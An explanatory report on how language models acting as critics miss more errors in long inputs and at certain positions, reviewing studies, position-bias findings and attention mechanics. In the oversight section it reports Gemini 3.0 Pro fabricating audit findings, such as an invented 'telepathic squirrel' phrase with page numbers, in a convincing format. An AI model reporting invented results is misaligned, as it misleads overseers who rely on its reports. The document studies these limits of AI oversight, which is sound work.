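# How language models' detection of errors falls with input length and error position

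## What it means for a model to miss an error in a long text

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find mistakes in contracts, program files, research papers and the work of other models. A model used this way is called a critic. In most studies, critics miss more errors as the input gets longer, and the chance of missing an error also depends on its position in the input. The worst position differs between studies, and some models get only slightly worse.

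In an imaginary case, one page of a railway's annual report puts the growth in passenger numbers at 10.9%, but the table underneath gives 5.7%. When a reader pastes that page into a chat window and asks for mistakes, the model points out the mismatch. When the reader uploads the whole 200-page report with the same request, the model flags some typos and a vague phrase but not the mismatch. The two figures come from an example in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test set of errors in Chinese financial documents. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, where four of five models caught more of the errors in published research papers when they received only the page with the error on it.

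A text can fit in a model's context window and still be too long for the model to check reliably. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are each about three quarters of an English word. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has a window of 128,000 tokens, or about 500,000 characters of code. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) found that GPT-4o missed more security flaws as files grew to 25,000 characters, about a twentieth of what its window can hold.

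Recall is the share of errors in the input that the critic reports. Precision is the share of the critic's reports that identify real errors. The false alarm rate is the share of error-free inputs that the critic flags. Error position is the distance from the start of the input to the error, as a fraction of the input's length. A local error is one that a reader can recognise from the sentence or line that contains it, such as the date "February 30, 2025", another example from He and colleagues. The railway's growth figure is a cross-passage error, because neither number looks wrong until someone compares them.

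### Searching without a search term

Much of what researchers know about how models handle long inputs comes from needle tests, which place one known item at a chosen depth in a long text and ask the model to find it. If the question is "How much did passenger numbers grow?", the model can search for the words "passenger numbers", answer from the passage that matches, and disregard the rest. "Find any mistake in this report" has no equivalent search terms. A wrong figure looks just like a right one, so the model has to judge every passage. Sovrano and colleagues make the same distinction for code, contrasting the usual needle test, which asks for one item, with finding a security flaw, which requires reasoning over the whole file.

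Cross-passage errors make the search larger still. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could detect contradictions in documents averaging about 38 sentences. A document of 38 sentences contains 703 pairs of sentences, any of which might conflict, and one ten times as long contains 72,010. No model checks the pairs one at a time, but the count gives an idea of how much faster the task grows than the text.

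Instructions can narrow the search. Sovrano and colleagues named the type of flaw in each request, such as path traversal, a weakness that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. Son and colleagues asked for every error in the paper. Scores from these two kinds of request can't be compared directly, because a model asked to find every error has far more to check.

### Four ways to test for an effect of length

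Researchers have measured the effect of length in four main ways, and they support quite different conclusions.

Researchers can test the effect of length by padding, which means keeping a flawed passage unchanged and surrounding it with more and more text. If a model catches the flaw in a file of 4,000 characters but misses it in one of 25,000, the miss can't be explained by a harder flaw, because the flaw is the same in both. The choice of filler matters because a model can easily tell random text from the passage being tested. Sovrano and colleagues used code from the same file or the same project. Padding can also change the error's relative position. An error 2,000 characters from the start of both files is at position 0.5 in the short one and 0.08 in the long one, so a study that only pads changes length and position together.

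Placing the same flaw at different depths in a text of constant length separates the effect of position from that of length. Sovrano and colleagues varied both. They took five flaws of each of three types, put each into a block of roughly 500 characters, and moved it in steps of 500 characters through files of four sizes. This is about the cleanest causal test on the subject, but it covers only 15 distinct flaws. The results also depend on the material and the model doing the checking. In the code files, models tended to miss flaws near the end. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test with errors at varied positions in long answers, found GPT-4o weakest in the middle and a smaller scoring model strongest near the end. Moving the error works best for local errors, because an error that spans passages has at least two positions, and moving one part also changes its distance from the other.

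A third approach compares the errors a model reports when given only the relevant segment with those it reports when given the whole document. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, gave models the same machine translations as short segments, as full documents and as groups of five documents, averaging 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens. The text and its errors are the same each time, so any difference in the total number of reported errors must come from how much text the model received at once. The models reported fewer errors on the longer inputs. This could mean only that they made fewer false reports, so Domhan and Zhu also compared the reports with human annotations. The comparison also cannot show whether a model read the text poorly or just gave a short answer, because a model writes ten lists of errors when it reviews ten segments separately but only one when it reviews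 the whole document.

Son and colleagues' page-only test reveals which page contains the error. It also suits only errors that can be detected from one page, so they left out errors in equations and proofs, which often depend on notation from elsewhere in the paper, and errors that span several sections. That left 36 cases.

Finally, a researcher can use existing documents unaltered and correlate misses with length. This design is realistic, takes little effort, and allows large samples. Sovrano and colleagues, for example, had 794 real files with known flaws. But its results are the easiest to misread, because long documents differ from short ones in many ways besides length.

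Most of the 794 files had fewer than 20,000 characters, and most flaws lay in the first 10,000. Only a long file can have a flaw far from its start, so flaw depth rises with file size. This was one reason for the follow-up experiment, which padded files and moved flaws.

Longer documents may also be harder to check for reasons other than length. In He and colleagues' test set, the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) that any model reached was 58% on stock research reports, which are short, and under 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. But these are different kinds of writing, and the errors differ too. The researchers planted conflicting clauses and wrong legal references in contracts, and wrong dates, sums and units in research reports. Regulatory documents scored 50%, higher than their length would suggest, and He and colleagues think the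 models had seen very similar regulations in training. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recall of inserted inconsistencies fell with length, particularly beyond 5,000 characters, but the experiments could not identify which features of the longer documents contributed.

F1 can fall on longer documents simply because errors are sparser there. He and colleagues' main set averages 4.2 errors in about 4,500 words, while their 24 longest documents average 3.5 errors in about 71,500 words, which makes errors about 19 times sparser in the long documents. Suppose a critic always catches half the errors and makes one false report every 2,000 words, regardless of document length. On the average main document, it makes about two correct reports and two false ones, for an F1 of 49%. On the average long document, it makes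 about two correct reports and 36 false ones, and its F1 drops to 9%. Real critics may well lose recall on prospectuses, but a drop in F1 doesn't prove that they do.

Error count can also hide part of a decline. Sovrano and colleagues counted an error as detected if the model named any line that the repair had changed. Under this rule, a model has more chances to be marked correct on a long file with a large repair.

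### Recall and false alarms

Recall here is the share of flawed documents that a critic flags. It has a weakness too, because a critic can reach 100% by flagging every document. The table compares two useless critics with two real results from Tan and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o documents with and without contradictions. In one condition they asked directly whether the document contradicted itself, and in the other the model also criticised its own answer. The precision columns follow by arithmetic, for a set in which half the documents are flawed and for one in which 1 in 20 is.

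| Critic | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision (half flawed) | Precision (1 in 20 flawed) | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every document | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| Flags no document | 0.000 | 0.000 | none | none | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o, direct request | 0.763 | 0.399 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 0.670 | 0.144 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.526 |

The last column is recall minus the false alarm rate. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls this quantity informedness and interprets it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a guess. A critic that flags 30% of documents at random will catch 30% of the flawed ones and flag 30% of the clean ones, so it scores zero, as do critics that flag everything or nothing. Unlike informedness, precision also depends on the share of documents that are flawed. Self-criticism lowered GPT-4o's recall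 but raised its informedness considerably, because the false alarm rate fell much further than recall did.

A model can also flag the right document without finding the error. Tan and colleagues note that a critic can list every sentence as evidence, which guarantees that the contradictory one is included but doesn't help a reader find it.

Recall alone can also mislead when models are compared with people. He et al. tested GPT-4o in May 2025 and gave human reviewers the same task. GPT-4o had higher recall in all three error categories. In the easiest category, its recall was 79% and the humans' was 61%, but its precision was only 39%, compared with 83% for the humans. In one false report, GPT-4o flagged the year in a sentence about a first-quarter report for 2025.

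Not every study allows the calculation. Each of the 83 papers that Son and colleagues used contains at least one error, so there are no clean inputs and no false alarm rate, only precision. Measuring precision accurately requires knowing every real error in the text. Son and colleagues counted any report outside their list as false, and experts who reviewed such reports on a handful of papers found only one that was genuine. By contrast, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) found many genuine errors among the extra reports in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*. Their experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents, and GPT-5 recovered 64% of them. On 50 research papers it also made 196 other suggestions, and Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of these to be real inconsistencies that the original authors had missed. Unless someone has checked the extra reports, precision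 on planted errors is best treated as a lower bound.

### When one model checks another

People mostly use critics when there is too much material to read, so the input is long. Son and colleagues point out that most systems for automated research rely on a model as judge, although nobody has validated such judges as reviewers of research. The best model in their test, OpenAI's o3 from spring 2025, found 21% of the known errors, and about one in sixteen of the errors it reported matched a known one.

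An overseer, the person responsible for the work, will tend to assume the work is sound if a critic reports no errors. Suppose 100 reports each contain one serious error. A critic with a recall of 0.8 passes 20 of them without a warning, and a critic with a recall of 0.3 passes 70. The overseer can't tell these reports from error-free ones by the critic's output. If the overseer measured recall on single pages and then uses the critic on whole reports, they may expect a recall of 0.8 when it is actually 0.3.

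The overseer also cannot count on a warning that the job was too big. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three defects in each of several research papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 in a small run of ten papers and 4 of 144 in a large run of 48. In the large run it also reported absurd phrases such as "telepathic squirrel", which none of the papers contained, in the requested format and with page numbers. The drop is weak evidence about the effect of length. The model had to fetch the papers from web links and may never have read some of them. The large run was also split into batches of eight papers, only one more than in an earlier batch where the model found 15 of 21 defects. The invented findings are more useful, because an overseer who checked only the form of the answer would have accepted them.

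Missed errors matter more when the critic's judgments are used in training. Developers often train a model on scores that another model assigns to its answers. An error that the scoring model misses then gets the same reward as correct work. If the scoring model's misses are concentrated in long answers, or in one part of them, training does little to remove errors there.

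## How length and position affect the finding of facts

Researchers have been studying how well models find facts for longer than they have been studying error detection. Fact-finding tests give a rough upper limit on error detection, because a model that can't find a passage when the question describes it is unlikely to notice that the passage is wrong. In 2023, models missed facts in the middle of inputs only a few thousand tokens long. Newer models pass simple tests at far greater lengths, but they still lose accuracy when the question and the answer share few words, when other passages resemble the one with the answer, or when the answer takes several steps to reach.

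### The U-shaped curve of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions came from real Google searches. A search system picked the other passages, which closely matched the question but didn't answer it. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, so even 30 passages added up to only a few thousand tokens. They varied the position of the passage with the answer from first to last and kept everything else the same.

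Accuracy was highest when the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. Changing only the answer's position could lower the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model of the time, by more than 20 percentage points. This model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% when it received no passages and had to rely on its training. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

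A larger context window didn't help. The standard and extended versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost identical curves on inputs that fitted into both. GPT-4 scored higher overall on a sample of 500 questions, but its curve was also U-shaped. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did better only on late passages, while the two larger versions did better on passages at both ends.

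In the second task, each input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, with no ordinary language, and the model had to return the partner of a requested identifier. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but the lowest score among the other models was 45.6%. When Liu and colleagues put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect. A model processes its input in order, so with the identifier placed first, it could compare each pair with that identifier as it reached it.

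Putting the question first made almost no difference on the Wikipedia task, probably because a question partly matches many passages, while an identifier matches exactly one entry. A critic told to find any mistake has no specific text to match, wherever the instruction is placed.

### Why simple needle tests became easy

In the usual needle test, the question repeats some of the words in the needle, the sentence hidden in the text. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) argues that near-perfect scores on this test mostly show that models can match words. Chroma ran its own needle tests on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, with eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew longer, but the needle's position made no notable difference.

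Some harder tests avoid using the same words in the question and the passage that answers it. In NoLiMa, a test that Chroma describes, one question is which character has been to Helsinki. The only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Other tests add distractors, which are passages on the same topic that don't quite answer the question.

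Tests with several needles require the model to tell similar items apart. In multi-round co-reference resolution, the model must find a particular request, such as the third, among many similar ones in a long conversation. Newer models don't always do better at this. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was worse than its predecessor at finding several needles in a long input, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. In the hardest tests, the model has to find one needle before it can tell what to look for next.

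### What makes accuracy fall faster

Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out short extracts for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable. But it published its code, and its experiments are useful because they change one feature of the input at a time.

The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions and scored the resemblance with software that compares the meanings of texts. Accuracy fell faster with input length when the needle resembled the question less. The better models found even the less similar needles in short inputs, so the questions weren't too hard in themselves.

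In the distractor experiment, models had to find the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. One distractor gave advice from a college professor, and another gave a classmate's advice that the narrator no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop in accuracy grew with input length. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. A financial report contains many natural distractors, since the same kind of figure appears for many years and divisions.

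Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text, although it seemed likely that a needle would stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma doesn't have an explanation. If the effect is general, tests that use shuffled filler make models look better than they would on real documents.

In a more realistic experiment, models answered 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and shortened versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did better on the shortened versions. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't include the dates, although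 it did.

The last experiment comes closest to error detection. Models had to copy a long run of one word with a single different word in it, such as one "apples" among thousands of "apple". They did worse as the run grew, and they put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning. Claude Opus 4 sometimes pointed out the odd word before copying or instead of copying, although it was told only to reproduce the text. The odd word is very easy to see because all the words around it are identical. Because the output grows with the input, a low score may reflect trouble with writing as well as with reading.

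### The share of the window that the input fills

Studies disagree about the U-shape. Those with inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens tended to find it, while one with inputs of around 100,000 tokens did not. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the pattern depends on how much of the model's context window the input fills.

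One study tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each input had a short passage at the start, middle or end of a long stretch of irrelevant text, and filled between 6% and 100% of the window. A typical passage said that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. One question was about a stated fact, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. Another required an inference, such as whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

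Veseli and colleagues measured the U-shape by subtracting accuracy in the middle from accuracy at the start and from accuracy at the end, then adding the two differences. A model that scored 90% at the start, 70% in the middle and 85% at the end would get 20 + 15 = 35 points. The measure is zero unless accuracy is lower in the middle than at both ends.

The U-shape in accuracy was clearest in inputs that filled up to half the context window. It was strongest when the input filled about 38% of the window for stated facts and 25% for inferences. In longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held steady. The models then did better the closer the relevant passage was to the end.

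At 450 words a page, the railway's 200-page report from the earlier example comes to about 120,000 tokens. That nearly fills a window of 128,000 tokens, so under this pattern a model would be most likely to miss facts in the opening pages. In a window of a million tokens, the same report takes up 12%, and the model would be most likely to miss facts in the middle. The prediction for the larger window is a guess, because Veseli and colleagues tested no window larger than 128,000 tokens.

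### When the model answers the wrong question

A long input can also contain the task itself, surrounded by other material. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school maths problems, each placed either in the middle or at the end of a long text, with 50 problems per condition. The filler was solved maths problems, unanswered maths problems, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 64,000 tokens (60,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2), first for problems at the end and then for those in the middle. The four newer models are in the lower rows.

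| Model | Solved problems as filler | Unanswered problems as filler | Unrelated prose as filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 | 98 → 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 | not reported |
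| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | not reported |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 | not reported |

Each problem is worth two points, so small differences mean little, but many of these differences are large. Three of the four newer models lost almost no points among solved problems, but all four lost between 18 and 54 points among unanswered ones. Most of the older models had no trouble with unrelated prose, so a long input and a middle position weren't enough on their own to make them fail.

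The wrong answers suggest that in many cases the model could do the maths but solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the input matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Some matches would occur by chance because the answers are often small whole numbers.

Zhang and colleagues also included the problem twice in inputs of 8,000 tokens, using the type of filler that lowered each model's score most. Placing both copies in the middle helped some models a lot and others not at all. Kimi k2.5 rose from 40% to 92%, but Qwen stayed at 4%. With one copy in the middle and another at the end, all nine models came within four points of their score for a single problem at the end. At 64,000 tokens, the repeat at the end fully restored the scores of two of the four models tested,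 and the other two remained 10 and 12 points short.

These numbers may not reflect position alone, because a copy at the end also makes it clearer which problem the model should solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that competition between questions may explain part of the drop. They also never put the problem at the start, so the results can't show whether performance follows a U-shaped curve or is simply better for late material.

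### Frontier models at 256,000 and one million tokens

The strongest models now accept about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of that size for the model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. But developers publish few results showing how accuracy changes within such a window. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven well-known families of long-context tests in the announcements of four recent Chinese models and found none in the main results tables.

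GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, is one of the more demanding tests that developers report. The input describes a network as a long list of links between nodes with meaningless names. In one version, the model must carry out a breadth-first search, which means finding every node the starting node links to, then every node those link to, and so on. An easier version, called Parents, asks which nodes link directly to a given node. Answers are scored by F1, which falls when the model leaves out correct nodes or includes wrong ones.

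Agentpedia, a website that covers model releases, lists GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. On the breadth-first search task, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On the Parents task, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

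At the same input length, Mythos 5 therefore found direct links almost perfectly but lost about a fifth of the possible score on chains of links. Small error rates compound in a chain. If each lookup succeeded 97.5% of the time, nine lookups in a row would all succeed only 80% of the time. The drop between 256,000 and a million tokens is harder to interpret because, as Chroma notes, a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, which makes the task harder as well as longer.

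Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a different long-context test, ProgramBench, in which a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, and Fable 5 passed 86.3%. Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context coding because some runs fill the whole million-token window. But the score averages over runs of very different lengths, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls as the window fills.

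### From finding facts to finding errors

A critic that can't reliably retrieve two figures from a report has little chance of noticing that they conflict. When the models that Veseli and colleagues tested got the stated fact wrong, they answered the matching inference question correctly only 35% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would score about 50%. When they got the stated fact right, they scored 72% to 82% on the inference, and position mattered much less.

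A model's success at retrieving facts is only weak evidence that it can detect errors. Chroma found that retrieval accuracy falls faster with input length when the question is less similar to the answer. A request to find any mistakes doesn't resemble any particular passage, so accuracy would probably fall faster still. This is an extrapolation, because Chroma always asked about something specific.

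Position also affects retrieval and error detection differently. In retrieval tests, models usually do well on material near the end of the input, but Sovrano and colleagues found that models tended to miss security flaws near the end of code files. An overseer who placed the riskiest pages last because of retrieval results could make the model more likely to miss errors in them.

A simple check can show whether a critic missed an error because it could not find the facts or because it did not compare them. Suppose a critic passes the railway's report without mentioning that the growth figures in the text and the table conflict. The overseer can attach the whole report in a fresh session and ask what figure the text gives, then do the same for the table. If either answer is wrong, the model has trouble finding the figures at that length. If both are right, it could find them but did not compare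 them, and better retrieval would not have caught the error.

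## Why attention weakens with length and favours some positions

Language models use a calculation called attention to combine information from different parts of a text. Attention divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens in the input, so each passage's share tends to shrink as the input grows. Other features of the models favour tokens near the start or the end. These mechanisms partly explain why models miss facts in long inputs, but a model can also find the right passage and still answer incorrectly.

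### Scores, weights and a weighted sum

A model stores each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates that list in a series of layers. In each layer, it computes three more lists from every hidden state, called the query, key and value. The query represents the kind of information that would help with its token, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value holds the information itself.

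Suppose the input is the railway's annual report followed by the question "How much did passenger numbers grow?", and the model is about to write its answer. To update the last token, the model first compares that token's query with the key of every token in the report. It multiplies the query and key number by number and adds up the products, which gives a high score when the two match.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally, the model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The sum consists mostly of information about growth if the growth figure has a weight of 0.9, but contains little of it if the weight is 0.02.

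Each layer has many attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different queries, keys and values. A large model has dozens of layers.

### Dilution in a simple case

Suppose one relevant token has a score of s + d, and the other n − 1 tokens all have a score of s. Softmax gives the relevant token a weight of e^(s+d) / (e^(s+d) + (n − 1)e^s). Dividing the top and bottom by e^s leaves

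weight = e^d / (e^d + n − 1).

The weight depends only on the margin d and the number of tokens n. The table shows it for two margins.

| Tokens in the input | Weight if d = 10 | Weight if d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.00015 |

The relevant token matches the query equally well in every row, but its weight falls as the number of competing tokens grows, which researchers call dilution. The weight stays constant only if the margin between the relevant token's score and the others' grows with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models have difficulty maintaining such margins.

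Unlike in the simple case, real competing tokens don't all score the same, and a few close matches can take more weight than thousands of irrelevant tokens. A model also has many heads, and only some of them need to find the passage. Training on long inputs can also widen the margin between the passage's score and those of its competitors.

Designers can also change the calculation. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that the margin grows too. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor for the whole model isn't enough, because different heads need different amounts of sharpening. Some recent models use softmax in only some layers. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that 69 of Kimi K3's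 93 layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead. The formula therefore can't predict how much a particular model will lose.

### Dilution measured inside a model

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to read a collection of documents and give the number of the one that answers a question. Each training input contained 256 documents, while test inputs contained up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. The first two columns of results come from a single layer, just before the model produces its answer.

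| Documents | Share of the layer's output from the relevant document | At least one head ranks it first | Model answers correctly | Search system answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a signal of similar strength, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents. In every row, at least one head ranked the relevant document first more often than the model gave the right answer.

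The search system in the last column scores each document separately, so it has no softmax over the collection, yet its accuracy also fell steeply. Larger collections contained more documents that closely resembled the right one, which made the task harder for any method. Dilution can therefore explain at most the model's losses beyond those of the search system. Gemini-3-flash, a Google model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. That is close to the search system's decline, so it provides little evidence about dilution.

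Two changes that reduce the competition without changing the documents provide better evidence. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the collection's size raised accuracy on 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Passing only the 256 highest-scoring documents to the later layers raised it to 18.8%. Both results are close to the search system's 20.2%. Dilution was therefore a major cause in this model, but a model trained on much longer inputs might be less affected.

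### Early tokens have more routes to the answer

Models that generate text have a causal mask, which lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. With several layers, this favours the start of the text. The second token takes in some of the first token's information in one layer and passes it on in the next, so the first token's information reaches the last token both directly and through the tokens in between.

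The table shows how much each token in a three-token text contributes to the last token's final state, assuming every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can use.

| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, with each token keeping half of its previous state | 32% | 24% | 44% |

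*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network with only attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models don't behave like this because they have residual connections, which add each layer's result to the token's existing state instead of replacing it. The last row includes a simple version of these connections, and there the middle token contributes least.

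The formula in the last row comes from *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), which found the same shape in real networks before any training. Chowdhury measured how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final state of a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Influence was high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end, and this overall shape remained after training. In the untrained network, the rise at the end was limited to the very last token, so residual connections alone can't explain why trained models find facts throughout the last part of a text.

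In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested a similar theory of how influence varies with position on ten trained models with up to 176 billion parameters. The theory's average distance from the measured pattern was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. They also strengthened or weakened the attention layers in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

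These are successful predictions about influence, mostly on texts of 256 tokens. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues showed that models miss facts stated in tokens with little influence.

### Position encodings favour nearby tokens

The attention scores described so far don't depend on word order, so most models add a position encoding. The most common one, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends partly on the distance between the two tokens.

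RoPE tends to lower the scores of distant tokens. *CoPE* (2026) reports that RoPE also weakens the preference for related tokens over random ones as the distance grows. In terms of the simple case, moving a passage further away shrinks d, while adding text raises n. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) reports that shrinking the distances RoPE uses raised attention to the middle third of the text in one test.

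The mask and the encoding therefore have opposite effects. Wu and colleagues calculated where these effects balance for a simpler encoding, which subtracts a fixed penalty m from the score for each token of distance. After t layers, influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With a penalty of 0.01, the peak is about 2,400 tokens back for 24 layers and about 4,800 for 48. They found the same general pattern in small trained networks, where extra layers strengthened the preference for early items and position encodings weakened it.

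Chowdhury found that removing RoPE from an untrained network made almost no difference. This is consistent with the other results because queries and keys are random before training, so rotating them has no systematic effect on their scores.

This balance could help explain why early passages lost their advantage in Veseli and colleagues' tests when the input filled most of the context window. The start of a longer input is further from the question, so the encoding reduces attention to it more. Veseli and colleagues didn't measure attention, so this explanation is a guess.

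### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so an attention head has to distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. In most models, much of that weight then goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which a 15-billion-parameter model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token. Adding a gate that allows a head to output almost nothing cut this to 4.8%. The gated model also scored 58.8 on a long-context test at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the original.

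Experiments disagree on whether attention sinks cause position bias. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (*Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, 2025) trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Disrupting the sinks removed the advantage of early words but didn't affect recall of recent ones. Rizwan and colleagues found that sink size and position bias varied independently across four tiny models.

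The second result is weak evidence. Two of the four models did no better than chance, and the other two answered about 30% of the questions correctly, only slightly above the 25% they would have scored by picking any answer that appeared in the text. The word-list experiment is more convincing, and it links sinks only to the preference for early material.

### What training rewards

Training can also teach a model to favour certain positions. When Salvatore and colleagues trained models to recall a whole list in any order, the models started from the beginning. When the task was to recall only the last few words, they did better on later words. Training on both tasks gave two GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. A larger Llama model recalled nearly every word wherever it was, but tended to start its answers with words from either end.

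The preference for early words seems to depend on processing words in order. It also appeared in a recurrent network, which processes one word after another, but not in T5, which can use the words on both sides of each word. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports a U-shaped curve in Falcon Mamba 7B, which doesn't use attention, so attention can't be the only cause.

In the small networks of Wu and colleagues, accuracy was U-shaped only when the training answers were always in the first or last position. Both sets of experiments show that such training can produce the curve, but not that it did so in commercial models, because the researchers didn't examine those models' training text.

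### Finding a passage without using it

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked inside three open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters to distinguish failing to find a passage from failing to use it. They reused two tasks from Liu and colleagues, with either 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 passages in each input.

Each layer had its own probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the last token's hidden state which pair or passage contains the answer. With the identifiers, the best layer's probe was almost always right, even when the model answered wrongly. With the passages, the best probe was also more accurate than the model at every position. This pattern is the "know but don't tell" in the paper's title.

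The probes needed later layers to locate material in the middle of the input. The model answered correctly less often for positions where the probe did best at a later layer. A model may therefore locate some passages too late to make full use of them, although a correlation can't prove this.

The comparison favours the probe, which only has to identify a location, while the model has to produce the answer. A successful probe also shows only that the hidden state contains the location, which the model may be unable to use in that form. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and using it are different abilities.

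### Length effects when retrieval is perfect

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied the same question by varying the model's input. They split short problems in arithmetic, school maths, general knowledge and programming into the necessary information and a question. They put the information at the start, the question at the end and up to about 30,000 tokens of essays in between.

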